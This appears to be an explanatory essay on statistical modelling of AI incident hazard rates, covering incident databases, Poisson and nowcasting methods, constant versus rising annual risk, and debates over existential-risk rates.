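# Modeling AI incident hazard rates that change as capabilities scale

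## Hazard rates and the records of AI incidents

A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Actuaries use hazard rates for human deaths and engineers use them for machine failures, and in both fields the rate usually changes with age. People who study the risks of artificial intelligence apply the same idea to harm from AI systems, from wrongful arrests to global catastrophe. This rate could also change over time. Developers train new models with more computing power, the new models can do more, and more people use them, while companies learn to prevent some of the failures of earlier models. The rate could rise for some kinds of harm and fall for others. Many estimates of AI risk nevertheless give a single annual probability, as if the risk were the same every year.

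Estimating a hazard rate from data requires a record of AI incidents, which are events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Databases differ considerably in their rules for recording incidents, so what a rising count can mean depends on the database.

### From a rate to a probability

If an event can happen only once and has not happened by time t, the chance that it happens in the next short interval Δ is about h(t) × Δ, where h(t) is the event's hazard rate at time t. The approximation becomes exact as Δ shrinks towards zero.

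To get a probability for a whole year, we can divide the year into many short slices of length Δ. The chance of getting through one slice without the event is 1 − h(t) × Δ. The chance of getting through all of them is the product of those terms, which approaches exp(−H) as the slices shrink, where H is the cumulative hazard, the hazard rate summed over the year. The probability that the event happens during the year is therefore 1 − exp(−H).

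If the hazard rate is 0.01 a month, the cumulative hazard H over twelve months is 0.12, and the probability that the event happens in that time is 1 − exp(−0.12), or about 11 percent. Adding up the monthly rates gives 12 percent, which is slightly too high because the sum doesn't account for the chance that the event has already happened. The gap grows with the rate. At 0.1 a month, H is 1.2, so the sum gives 120 percent, while the probability is about 70 percent.

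The chance of an incident during the year depends only on the total hazard H. A rate that climbs linearly from zero to 0.02 a month over the year also gives H = 0.12 and the same 11 percent chance. But three quarters of that hazard falls in the last six months, and someone who used the 11 percent for the next year would start from half the true rate.

Most AI incidents can recur, and for these the counterpart of the hazard rate is the intensity, the expected number of events per unit of time. Unlike a probability, an intensity can exceed 1, such as 30 incidents a month. Models of AI catastrophe mostly use hazard rates, while models of public incident counts use intensities.

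The word "hazard" has a second meaning in AI policy. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a public monitor of AI harm. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an "AI incident" as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights or damage to property. It defines an "AI hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. These hazards can be counted, like near misses or newly found flaws, whereas a hazard rate measures the risk of a future event.

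### The Poisson process

The usual starting model for recurring events is the Poisson process, which rests on three assumptions. Events are independent, so given the intensity, the number of events in March does not help predict the number in April. The intensity is fixed in advance, so events do not raise or lower it. Finally, events occur one at a time.

In the homogeneous version, the intensity is also constant. At 30 incidents a month, the expected count for a year is 360. The variance is 360 too, because the mean and variance of a Poisson count are equal. The standard deviation is therefore about 19, so a modeller should expect most years to have between roughly 320 and 400 incidents.

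The nonhomogeneous version keeps all three assumptions and lets the intensity follow a schedule over time, for instance one that doubles every two years. The expected count for any period is then the area under the intensity curve over that period. Writing λ(t) for the intensity and Λ for that area between times a and b, the probability of exactly k events is

P(k events between a and b) = exp(−Λ) × Λ^k / k!, where Λ = ∫ λ(t) dt from a to b.

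With k = 0 the formula gives exp(−Λ), so the chance of at least one event is 1 − exp(−Λ), the same expression as for a one-off event. An intensity that climbs steadily from 20 to 40 a month over a year has the same expected total, 360, as a constant 30 a month, so a modeller needs monthly counts or several years of data to detect the increase.

AI harms fit these assumptions poorly. In late December 2025, xAI updated its chatbot Grok, and the update let users sexualise images of real women and minors. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) cites an estimate of 6,700 such images an hour. These harms were not independent, because one software change led to all of them. After the outcry, xAI limited image generation to paying subscribers, so the early events also changed the conditions for later ones.

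Database editors undo some of this clustering when they group harms into records. In July 2026, automated moderation on the chat platform Discord reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake over harmless images. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), which lists new records in the AI Incident Database, includes these bans as a single entry. A Poisson model may therefore fit the records better than it fits the harms. Where clusters remain after grouping, counts vary more than the model allows, and a modeller who ignores this overdispersion will be too confident about a trend.

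### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, is the source of the most widely quoted annual counts of AI incidents. Anyone can submit a news article, court filing or other document about an event, and human editors decide how to handle it. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the editors' rules and defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The editors record what public sources allege and do not rule on whether each claim is true.

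An event qualifies only if there is a specific occurrence, an identifiable AI system (though the exact model may be unknown), a causal role for that system, a real harm or credible near harm, and at least one source that supports the essentials. To judge the causal role, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. If a company's AI project leaks employee data through a lapse in ordinary access controls, the leak fails this test because the AI did nothing to cause it.

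Under the near-harm rule, editors count a near harm if a robot moves dangerously and a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down. The database therefore records few of the cases in which a system's internal safeguards work, so a modeller cannot use its near misses to tell how often those safeguards work.

By default, Atherton and McGregor exclude forecasts, general criticism of a product, routine downtime, model errors that stay inside testing or private drafts, and demonstrations of attacks that nobody has used to do harm. Much of this material goes into a separate class of "issues". *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) introduced this class after a backlog of such reports had built up. One of its examples is research in which small changes to a street sign fooled an image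 classifier, a weakness that nobody had exploited. Dangerous behaviour that researchers find in a laboratory will therefore mostly be missing from the incident count.

Each incident gets one record with a numbered incident ID. Editors add further articles about the same event, and any later lawsuit or regulator's finding, to that record. A "variant" is a distinct event that involves the same AI system as a known incident and has similar causes and harms. By default, editors can record it as a variant of that incident instead of opening a new one. McGregor and his colleagues proposed the category in 2022 because they expected generative models to make the curve of reported incidents "become vertical".

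Drawing these boundaries takes judgment, so the unit of the count is uneven. Atherton's list treats an investment scam network that used 15,500 web domains as one incident, but it has separate entries for two sets of apparently AI-generated airport videos about voters from the Kosovo diaspora, one supporting the politician Albin Kurti and one opposing him. The count also gives a death and a faulty legal brief the same weight. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* tries to correct for this by using a language model to sort 1,600 of the database's incidents by type and severity of harm. The initiative has spot-checked the results but has not completed a systematic validation.

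The rules for recording incidents also change. The second version of the editors' guide, dated October 2026, lets editors give separate records to a campaign and one of its events if both are useful for retrieval. If editors use that option often, the same events will produce a somewhat higher count than before.

Incidents that never reach the editors are probably the larger gap. Atherton told Booth that journalists cover only some incidents, that people submit only some of that coverage, and that rising counts partly reflect closer media attention. *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, adds that coverage leans towards English-language media and prominent cases.

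### The OECD monitor

The OECD replaced most of the human editing with software. Its monitor draws on Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same happening into events. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model, filters out AI-related events that look irrelevant, and the larger GPT-4o labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated. The software then classifies each article, and if most of an event's articles get a different label, the event takes that label. In the OECD's example, an event first labeled an incident becomes a hazard when two of its three articles describe a hazard.

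In a last step, the software compares each new event with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor and merges duplicates. It collects articles for only four days after an event. The OECD warns that later coverage is "likely to be misclassified as a separate event", so the monitor may count an event twice if a trial or an inquiry brings it back into the news. The AI Incident Database's editors would add the same coverage to the existing record.

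The definitions also differ. Suppose a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a scammer who has cloned a relative's voice. Atherton and McGregor treat this as a near harm, and therefore as an incident. Under the OECD definitions it looks more like a hazard, because the customer lost no money.

The OECD's monitor records far more events than the AI Incident Database. Stanford HAI reports that the monitor's count peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026 and averaged 326 a month over six months. That average works out at about 3,900 a year, more than ten times the database's count for 2025. By early December 2026, the OECD site listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards combined. The OECD's methodology page gives two different daily figures, around 10 incidents or hazards in one place and an average of 30 in another.

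In November 2024, the OECD switched from older machine-learning methods to its present language-model pipeline, and it is relabelling the earlier entries with the new method. Until it finishes, a jump at that date in a long series from this source could come from the change of classifier.

### California's self-driving reports

Both databases depend on what becomes public, whereas California's records of self-driving cars come from reports required by law. Under testing rules that took effect in 2014, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles has required companies with a testing permit to report every collision that involves property damage, injury or death within ten days, whoever was at fault. The companies have also filed annual reports of "disengagements", occasions when the self-driving system failed and handed over control or the test driver had to take over for safety.

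The annual reports include the miles each test vehicle drove in self-driving mode. Miles measure exposure, the amount of use in which harm could occur, so a modeller can estimate collisions per million miles instead of per year. Neither news-based database has a comparable measure.

The coverage is narrow, though. The testing rules exclude driver-assistance features in privately owned cars and miles driven in other states. The annual disengagement reports cover testing, so they omit miles driven under a permit for commercial service. Companies also have some discretion over which takeovers to count as required for safety, so two firms with the same technology could report different numbers. A disengagement is also much less serious than a crash, and many would have led to no harm even without a takeover.

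### The annual counts

The standard series of annual incident counts comes from the AI Incident Database, as reported in Stanford's AI Index. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025) reports 233 incidents for 2024, up 56.4 percent from 2023, which implies 149 that year. The 2026 edition repeats the 2024 count and reports 362 incidents for 2025, up another 55 percent. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) quotes the same three figures.

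The database's totals keep changing, including those for past years, according to both Stanford HAI and Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025). Different readers have also reached different totals for the same year. The news site TechRound reported that Cybernews, a security publication, had found 346 cases for 2025, 16 fewer than Stanford.

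The revisions come from how editors date records. They use the day the harmful event happened if they can establish it, and otherwise the date of a lawsuit or first report. A record added to the database in 2026 can therefore raise the total for 2025 or a much earlier year. For example, one record added in mid-2026 concerns a wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021.

Atherton's list for May to July 2026 shows how much late additions can raise a year's count. Of its 122 records, from Incident 1471 to Incident 1592, 72 are dated 2026, 37 are dated 2025, ten are older and three have no date. Stanford's chart cites a 2025 copy of the database, so its count of 362 for 2025 should exclude those 37. Unless editors have merged or withdrawn other records, a new count for 2025 would be about 400 or more.

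The published series has a smaller flaw of the same kind. The figure of 149 for 2023 comes from an edition that appeared more than a year after 2023 ended, while Stanford published the figures for 2024 and 2025 within months of the end of each year. Late records had longer to accumulate for 2023, so the step from 149 to 233 probably understates the growth that equal waiting times would show. A single fresh download also tends to understate the most recent growth, because its latest year is always the least complete. Atherton and McGregor advise researchers to note the date of any copy they audit. Researchers who compare several models also need to fit them all to the same copy, since a difference between two fits may otherwise come only from a difference between two downloads. The Stanford figures of 149, 233 and 362 are a workable fixed set, as long as researchers don't mix them with later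 totals.

The Stanford series has no annual total for 2026 yet, and the nearest substitute is the number of new records. In the February *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) counted 108 from November 2025 through January 2026. Atherton's May roundup added 109 for February to April, and the August roundup added 148 for May to July. By 21 September, the AI Incident Database's front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, featured Incident 1697, so the numbering had risen by at least 336 since the end of January.

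The number of new records per month depends as much on editorial work as on what AI systems did, so the rise from 109 to 148 does not show that harm rose. Reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election led Atherton to search the local press and work backwards through older cases, and a cluster of Kosovo records followed. He warns that such clusters partly reflect what he and his colleagues chose to research.

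### Measures of capability

A hazard model in which the incident rate depends on capability needs a numerical measure of capability. The most common choice is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, expressed in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a standard language model, a rough estimate is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

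Training compute measures an input to a model. Two models trained with equal compute can differ widely in ability if one developer had better data or more efficient methods. Training compute also doesn't account for the tools or extra computing time available to a model in use. A capability index measures output, using scores from many benchmarks (standard tests of skills such as mathematics or programming). It is built by fitting one ability number to each model and one difficulty number to each test. Because the tests overlap across models, the index can place two models on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

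The choice between compute and a capability index affects the form of the equation. Compute has a true zero, so a modeller can estimate an elasticity, the percentage change in the incident rate associated with a one percent change in compute. Index points, like degrees Celsius, have no natural zero, so a "one percent rise" in the index has no fixed meaning. The modeller has to estimate the change in the rate per point instead.

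Safeguards have no comparable scale. Stanford HAI found that nearly all leading developers publish results on shared capability benchmarks, while most entries in its table of safety and responsibility benchmarks are empty. A modeller can therefore quantify capabilities, which might raise the hazard rate, much more easily than safeguards, which might lower it.

Matching incidents to models is harder still. Booth reports that more than a third of the AI Incident Database's records since 2023 involve an unknown developer, often because a scam spread on a social network and nobody learned which tool had made the fake video. Modellers cannot look up the training compute of the system at fault in those cases. They can compare the yearly incident count with the compute or index score of that year's leading models, but capability, the number of users and press attention all rise together in the data.

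## What a constant annual probability assumes

Because capability is hard to measure and incidents are hard to match to models, the simplest approach is to assume a constant hazard rate. Forecasters often make this assumption in passing when they convert a probability for a long period into an annual one. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, Clancy (2023) used an annual probability of 1.6 percent for the arrival of transformative AI. He based it on a panel assembled by the funder Open Philanthropy, whose members estimated the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2043 at between about 10 and about 45 percent. Clancy's rate compounds over twenty years to 27.5 percent, the middle of that range. The panel's range covers the whole period, and the constant annual rate is Clancy's own assumption.

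### One total, several schedules

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of some AI catastrophe at 10 percent over the next ten years. The cumulative hazard is then −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. If the hazard rate is constant, it is a tenth of that per year, which gives an annual probability of about 1.05 percent.

If the hazard instead grows by half each year, the hazard in year n is h × 1.5^(n−1), where h is the hazard in the first year. The ten terms add up to 113.3 × h, which must equal 0.105, so h is about 0.00093. The chance of an incident is then about 0.09 percent in the first year and about 3.5 percent in the tenth. The constant rate is eleven times too high in the first year and less than a third of the true rate in the tenth. The two rates are nearly equal only in year seven.

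A hazard that falls by a third each year produces the same yearly figures in reverse order, and the same 10 percent.

| Chance of the event, if it has not happened yet | Constant | Grows by half each year | Falls by a third each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1.05% | 0.09% | 3.5% |
| Year 5 | 1.05% | 0.47% | 0.70% |
| Year 10 | 1.05% | 3.5% | 0.09% |
| Years 1–10 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Years 11–20 | 10% | 99.8% | 0.2% |

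The last row shows the danger of extrapolating past the tenth year. The 99.8 percent is not realistic, since it requires the hazard to grow more than two-thousandfold over twenty years. But a forecaster who knows only the ten-year total has no basis for the 10 percent in the first column either. Observing a decade without an incident would not favor any of the three schedules, because they all assign that outcome the same 90 percent chance.

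The schedule also determines when a safeguard is most useful. If the hazard rate is constant, a safeguard that halves it for three years lowers a ten-year risk of 10 percent to about 8.6 percent, whichever three years it covers. If the hazard instead grows by half each year, with the same ten-year risk, the safeguard lowers the risk to 9.8 percent when it covers the first three years and to 6.5 percent when it covers the last three. A developer should therefore care most about which safeguards will be working near the end of the period. This doesn't justify starting late, because many safeguards take years to build and test. The hazard can be even more concentrated than in this example. In the 75 percent catastrophe scenario of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), three quarters of it falls in the last three months.

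An insurer that mistakes a rising hazard for a constant one will not find out for years. For a policy that pays $100 million if the event happens, the constant rate suggests a premium of about $1.05 million a year, before costs and profit. If the hazard is in fact growing by half each year, the insurer collects roughly $6.3 million over the first six years against an expected payout of $1.9 million, so the policy appears very profitable. In year ten the insurer still charges $1.05 million, but the expected payout for that year is $3.5 million. Customers who knew the hazard was rising would go without cover in the early years and buy it in the later ones, which would increase the insurer's losses.

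### Rates that only seem to fall

Years without an incident can lower the rate an observer expects even when the true hazard has not changed. Suppose a hazard is constant but unknown, and is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.2 a year. The expected rate is initially the average of the two, about 0.1 a year. The chance of ten quiet years is exp(−0.01), or 99 percent, under the low rate and exp(−2), or 13.5 percent, under the high one. By Bayes' rule, ten quiet years cut the probability of the high rate from 50 percent to 0.135 / (0.135 + 0.990), or about 12 percent. The expected rate falls to 0.12 × 0.2 + 0.88 × 0.001, or about 0.025 a year.

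The 2.5 percent is the right estimate to use for the eleventh year. The fall to that figure does not show that safeguards improved, because under either hypothesis the hazard in year eleven is the same as in year one. Even if both possible hazards had risen by 5 percent a year throughout, the expected rate after ten quiet years would still have fallen, to about 2.6 percent.

The decline is smoother with a range of possible rates instead of two. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* describes a result from Peter Sozou's work on why people and animals discount future rewards. If the possible rates follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the chance of no event by time t is 1/(1 + kt), and the expected rate after t years without an event is k/(1 + kt). An expected rate of 10 percent a year would therefore fall to 5 percent after ten years without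 an event.

The statistician Frank Proschan explained the effect for machines in 1963, using failure records from the air conditioners of 17 Boeing 720 airplanes. Lindqvist (2006) recounts the case in *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems*. Proschan tested each plane's failures for a trend and found no significant one. He then pooled the times between failures from all the planes. The pooled data showed a falling failure rate, and a test of the hypothesis that every plane had the same constant rate gave a p-value of 0.007. He attributed this to the planes having different constant rates. Long gaps between failures came mostly from the reliable planes, so the longer a unit had run since its last repair, the more likely it was to belong to a reliable plane. Proschan drew on a theorem he had proved with Richard Barlow and Albert Marshall, which shows that any mixture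 of different constant rates has a falling rate overall.

A later analysis of the same data, which Lindqvist also reports, confirmed that the planes differed but also found that a unit's failure rate rose slightly with operating time (p = 0.022), by roughly 12 percent for each doubling. So the machines appeared to improve in the pooled record, although individually they were, if anything, getting slightly worse.

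Hard drives show the same pattern. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) warns that a fleet of drive models with different constant failure rates will appear to fail more often early on, even though no individual drive does. Data on AI products could mislead in a similar way. If companies withdraw chatbots after a first serious failure, the failure rate among the remaining products falls even if nobody has fixed anything.

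Researchers have already run into this problem with AI agents, measuring hazard over the length of a task rather than over calendar time. The research group METR tests agents on tasks of different lengths, measured by how long a human needs to complete them. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent has a constant hazard of failing for each minute a human would need. If so, the tasks an agent completes 80 percent of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. Other analysts then fitted more flexible curves and found that success drops off more slowly on long tasks than a constant hazard predicts. In 2026 Ord concluded that agents' hazard rates probably decline as a task goes on.

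Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that the curves cannot support this conclusion. Every task could have a constant hazard, and the overall curve would still look like a decline as long as some tasks were harder than others of the same length. Zhao's test instead uses repeated runs of each task. If the hazard within a task is constant, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total hazard as one run of a two-hour task, so the chance that both short runs succeed should equal the chance that the long one does. The long run's chance should be lower if the hazard rises during a task and higher if it falls. For five leading models in an earlier release of METR's data, the repeated runs suggested a rising hazard. This reading depends on several assumptions that Zhao states, and a looser link between human time and difficulty could produce the same pattern. In METR's later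 data, the answer depends on how the human times were obtained.

Proschan and Zhao could separate the explanations because they had several observations of the same plane or task. We can't observe a catastrophe repeatedly if it can happen only once. A long quiet period will lower any sensible estimate of its rate, but we can't tell from that period whether the world became safer or was fairly safe all along.

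### The dispute over constant existential risk

Philosophers have applied constant rates over periods much longer than ten years in arguments about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects. Many people who work on this risk believe that it is high and that reducing it has astronomical value. David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that the first belief undermines the second if the risk persists.

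He starts from a model of Ord's in which every century has the same value, v, and carries the same risk, r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which is four centuries' worth at a risk of 20 percent a century and 999 at 0.1 percent. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of surviving it by f × r. Surviving is worth v/r, counting this century and all the expected later ones, so the cut is worth f × v, whatever r is. A higher risk makes the cut larger in absolute terms but reduces the value of the future it protects by the same factor. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is therefore worth a tenth of a century. Even removing a tenth of the risk in every century to come is worth only five ninths of a century if r is 20 percent.

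The usual reply is that the risk will not persist. The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote of a "time of perils" in which a civilisation can destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. Ord, who puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, holds a similar view. According to *the discount rate is not zero*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he expects the catastrophe rate to vary over time and thinks it is unusually high now.

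Thorstad calculates that if the risk is 20 percent a century during a perilous period of two centuries and 0.01 percent a century afterward, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 160 centuries. If the perilous period lasts twenty centuries, the value drops to three centuries, because humanity would probably not survive to reach the safer period. If it lasts two centuries but the later risk is 1 percent a century, the value is 1.6 centuries. The reply therefore works only if the perilous period is short and the later risk is hundreds or thousands of times lower than today's.

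Thorstad doubts that anyone has given good grounds for such a fall. Pessimists think risk is high because of powerful new technology. Future technology will be more powerful still, so the same reasoning might predict a rising rate. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad finds little detail on how wisdom would cut risk a thousandfold. Settling other planets would guard against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk at only one in ten thousand this century. Thorstad takes an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. In this model, a richer society gains less from extra consumption and has more to lose, so it shifts enough labour and research into safety to drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model ties risk to consumption, while pessimists worry mainly about technology such as AI and engineered pathogens. The result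 also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, although each country would rather let the others pay.

Economic growth can also raise the hazard rate. In one scenario in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), nobody mitigates the risk from transformative AI, and the extinction hazard rises linearly over time as consumption grows exponentially. If such a hazard starts at zero and rises by 0.1 percentage points a year, it reaches 1 percent a year after a decade, and the expected time to extinction is about 40 years. With a constant hazard of 1 percent a year, the expected time is 100 years.

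One reply to Thorstad is that nobody knows the constant rate, even if there is one, and the mixture effect then gives more weight to low values. Rendall, in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, considers someone who finds two estimates of annual extinction risk equally credible: the economist Nicholas Stern's 0.1 percent, and a figure ten times lower that follows from Yew-Kwang Ng's criticism of Stern. The average rate, 0.055 percent, would leave a 0.4 percent chance of surviving 10,000 years. Averaging the two survival chances instead, as the rules of probability require, gives 18 percent, nearly all of it from the lower rate. The climate economist Martin Weitzman reached a similar result for discount rates, which *the discount rate is not zero* brings into the same debate.

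Uncertainty about the time of perils has the same effect. Someone who gives only a one in ten chance to Thorstad's most favourable case, with two perilous centuries and a later risk of 0.01 percent, still gets a value of about 16 centuries. Some dangers may also last only as long as a transition, such as building the first AI systems that outperform people at most tasks, but a constant rate per century includes them in every later century.

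Thorstad also sets aside the argument that advanced AI would itself end the perilous period, for instance by putting a single actor in charge who could manage the other risks. He says, reasonably, that the argument raises too many questions for one paper, but for AI risk this mechanism may be the most important one on either side. His figures show that over centuries the assumed path of the rate matters more than its present level, and neither he nor his critics have data on that path.

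### Where a constant rate is the right choice

Engineers widely use constant failure rates, often with good reason. NIST's *Exponential*, a page in the US standards agency's online statistics handbook, recommends them for the long middle stretch of a machine's life, after early defects have shown up and before parts wear out. Constant rates also suit failures with a steady outside cause, such as cosmic rays striking a chip.

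AI has no obvious equivalent of that middle stretch, but a constant rate still works over short horizons. A hazard that grows by half each year rises by only about 3.4 percent in a month and 11 percent in a quarter. Errors in the starting estimate will usually be larger than these increases. Using the 1 January rate for a full year would understate the year's hazard by about a fifth. The starting estimate has to be recent, because a ten-year average is a poor guide to next month if the rate has been changing.

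A constant rate is also the sensible model when there are very few events. Under a constant rate, events are equally likely to fall anywhere in the period, so the Laplace test checks for a trend by comparing their average date with the midpoint. With three events in ten years, the average would have to fall at least 8.2 years in for the test to reject a constant rate in favour of a rising one at the usual 5 percent level. A hazard that grew by half every year would put the average at about 7.7 years, so the test would often miss that growth with three events. It takes about eight events to have a good chance of detecting it. With fewer, a fitted slope mostly reflects chance, and with none, the record can only put an upper limit on the average rate. Public incident counts run to hundreds a year, and a constant rate clearly does not fit them.

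Lindqvist writes that the usual procedure for repairable machines is to test for a trend first and let the intensity change with time only if the test finds one. This is reasonable for a machine such as an air conditioner. For AI, finding no trend in a handful of events is weak evidence that the rate is constant, and there are other reasons to expect it to change, such as rapidly growing use.

When a modeller has no evidence on whether the rate is rising or falling, a constant rate is a fair way to divide up a known total, because it adds no claim about timing. It is much less reliable beyond the period that the total covers. For example, a modeller who thinks the growing and falling schedules in the table are equally likely should put the chance for years 11 to 20 at about 50 percent, rather than the 10 percent that the constant rate gives. This uncertainty about direction is a reason to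 give a wide range for the later years.

In 1965, MIL-HDBK-217, a US military handbook for predicting the reliability of electronic parts, applied a constant rate too broadly, giving every single-chip integrated circuit the same 0.4 failures per million hours. The National Academies describe the 1979 revision as an inadequate fix for memory chips, citing a case in which engineers extrapolated from the model for 4K chips. Applying a failure rate measured on one generation of AI models to the next risks the same error.

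Modellers can keep most of the simplicity of a constant rate without extrapolating it far into the future. NIST points out that a series of constant rates, one for each week or month, can approximate any changing rate, much as short straight lines approximate a curve. An analyst of AI incidents could hold the rate fixed for a quarter, re-estimate it from the newest records, and require separate evidence for any forecast beyond the next few quarters.

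## Separating the incident rate from use and reporting

An analyst who re-estimates the rate of AI incidents every quarter is still counting records. The number of records can rise because AI systems cause harm more often each time someone uses them, because people use them more, or because journalists and database editors catch a larger share of the harm. The expected count is the product of three factors:

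recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × probability of being recorded

Suppose people hold 10 million conversations with a chatbot in a year, 20 in every million cause harm, and 5 percent of the harms reach a database. That makes 200 harms and 10 records. Doubling the number of conversations, the rate of harm, or the share of harms reported would double the number of records.

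| | Conversations | Harms per million | Share recorded | Harms | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 10 million | 20 | 5% | 200 | 10 |
| Use doubles | 20 million | 20 | 5% | 400 | 20 |
| Harm per conversation doubles | 10 million | 40 | 5% | 400 | 20 |
| Share recorded doubles | 10 million | 20 | 10% | 200 | 20 |

In the last row, nobody suffers any extra harm. The count can also rise while harm per conversation falls. If use triples, harm per conversation halves, and the share recorded rises by a third, the count doubles.

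The AI Incident Database's count of incidents rose by 55 percent from 2024 to 2025, according to Stanford HAI. If use tripled over that year and the share of incidents recorded stayed the same, incidents per use fell by about half. If use tripled but the share recorded halved, incidents per use hardly changed.

If the share of harms that reach the database is constant, an analyst can measure a trend without knowing that share, because it cancels out when one year's count is divided by another's. But the share is unlikely to be constant. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six hurdles between a harm and a database. The harm has to be detectable, someone has to recognise AI as the cause, a record has to survive, someone has to report it, the database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's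 definition. If 60 percent of cases clear each hurdle, 4.7 percent of harms end up in the database. If 70 percent clear each hurdle, 11.8 percent do, so the count would be two and a half times as high for the same number of harms.

A single publisher can also change the incident count. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) describes a catalogue of AI agent failures in which one independent research site supplies the largest share of sources. The paper warns that the catalogue's counts depend on who publishes and do not estimate how common the failures are.

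### Incidents not yet recorded

Late additions leave the counts for the most recent months too low. Epidemiologists have the same problem with disease cases and call the correction nowcasting. It requires two dates for each case, when it happened and when it entered the records. *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* arranges the cases in a "reporting triangle", with a row for each event date and a column for each length of delay. The rows for recent dates are incomplete, and the analyst estimates the missing cells from older rows.

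Suppose editors recorded half of each older month's incidents by the end of that month, 80 percent by a month later and all of them by a month after that. If the latest three months had 40 incidents each, their counts would now be 40, 32 and 20, which looks like a steep fall. Dividing each count by the share expected to be recorded by now gives 40 for every month. Insurers use a similar procedure, the chain ladder, for claims that customers have yet to file, and *Nowcasting by Bayesian Smoothing* adapts it to epidemics. The shares have to come from older months because an incident from last month cannot yet have been recorded six months late.

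Analysts who count incidents by report date avoid incomplete months but see changes late. In *Nowcasting the COVID‐19 pandemic in Bavaria*, the estimated number of new cases levelled off around 20 March 2020 and then fell, while reported cases were still rising rapidly.

The correction fails when the delays change. *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number* therefore lets them vary over time, and stresses that the maximum delay must be long enough to cover almost all cases. Both conditions are hard to meet for AI incidents. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an average delay of 170 days in the AI Incident Database for incidents with self-driving cars. For deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI), delays were often several years before 2019, but since 2021 the median has been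 one day, and 97.7 percent of incidents appeared within four months.

The recent deepfake delays seem too short to include the editors' backlog. About two fifths of the dated records in Atherton's list for May to July 2026 concerned events at least four months old. That list covers all kinds of incident, not just deepfakes, but the one-day figure probably measures mostly how fast the press reported a fake. If so, a correction based on it leaves out the time editors took to add the record.

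Nowcasting also magnifies noise. Abraham and colleagues multiplied the newest month's deepfake count by up to five. At that factor, three recorded incidents become an estimate of 15, and ordinary random variation in the count gives that estimate a standard deviation of almost nine. Correcting for delays also cannot recover harms that will never reach the database.

### Dividing by exposure

To turn a corrected count into a rate, an analyst needs a measure of use that covers the same systems, places and dates as the incidents. Even for self-driving cars, miles driven is an imperfect measure. Abraham and colleagues divided 39 incidents by 23.4 million test miles in California and got 1.67 per million miles, but some of the incidents happened in other states, where the miles weren't counted.

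Chatbots and other general-purpose AI have no measure of use like miles. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), an insurance-industry report, builds a substitute. Its incident index averages four series: generative AI records in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and by Anthropic, such as banned accounts and reports of child abuse material. Its usage index combines the number of people using ChatGPT and Gemini, daily messages, tokens processed and business spending on AI models. From 2023 to 2025, incidents grew by roughly 100 percent a year and usage by roughly 350 percent a year, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by about 80 percent over the whole period.

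The fall remained when Trout and colleagues left out any single series. Among the 36 versions that left out two, it disappeared only in the one without database records or lawsuits, which relied on company disclosures that barely cover 2023. The size of the fall depends heavily on the denominator. Database incidents per dollar of business spending fell by 91 percent in two years, while OpenAI's moderation actions per ChatGPT message fell by only 12.5 percent from 2024 to 2025, the only period that both the moderation and message data cover.

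Some of the growth in usage may not create more opportunities for harm. Newer reasoning models generate many more tokens to answer the same question, and Google's token count includes the AI in its ordinary search results. An analyst who divides incidents by tokens will see the rate fall even if people ask the same questions and get the same harmful answers.

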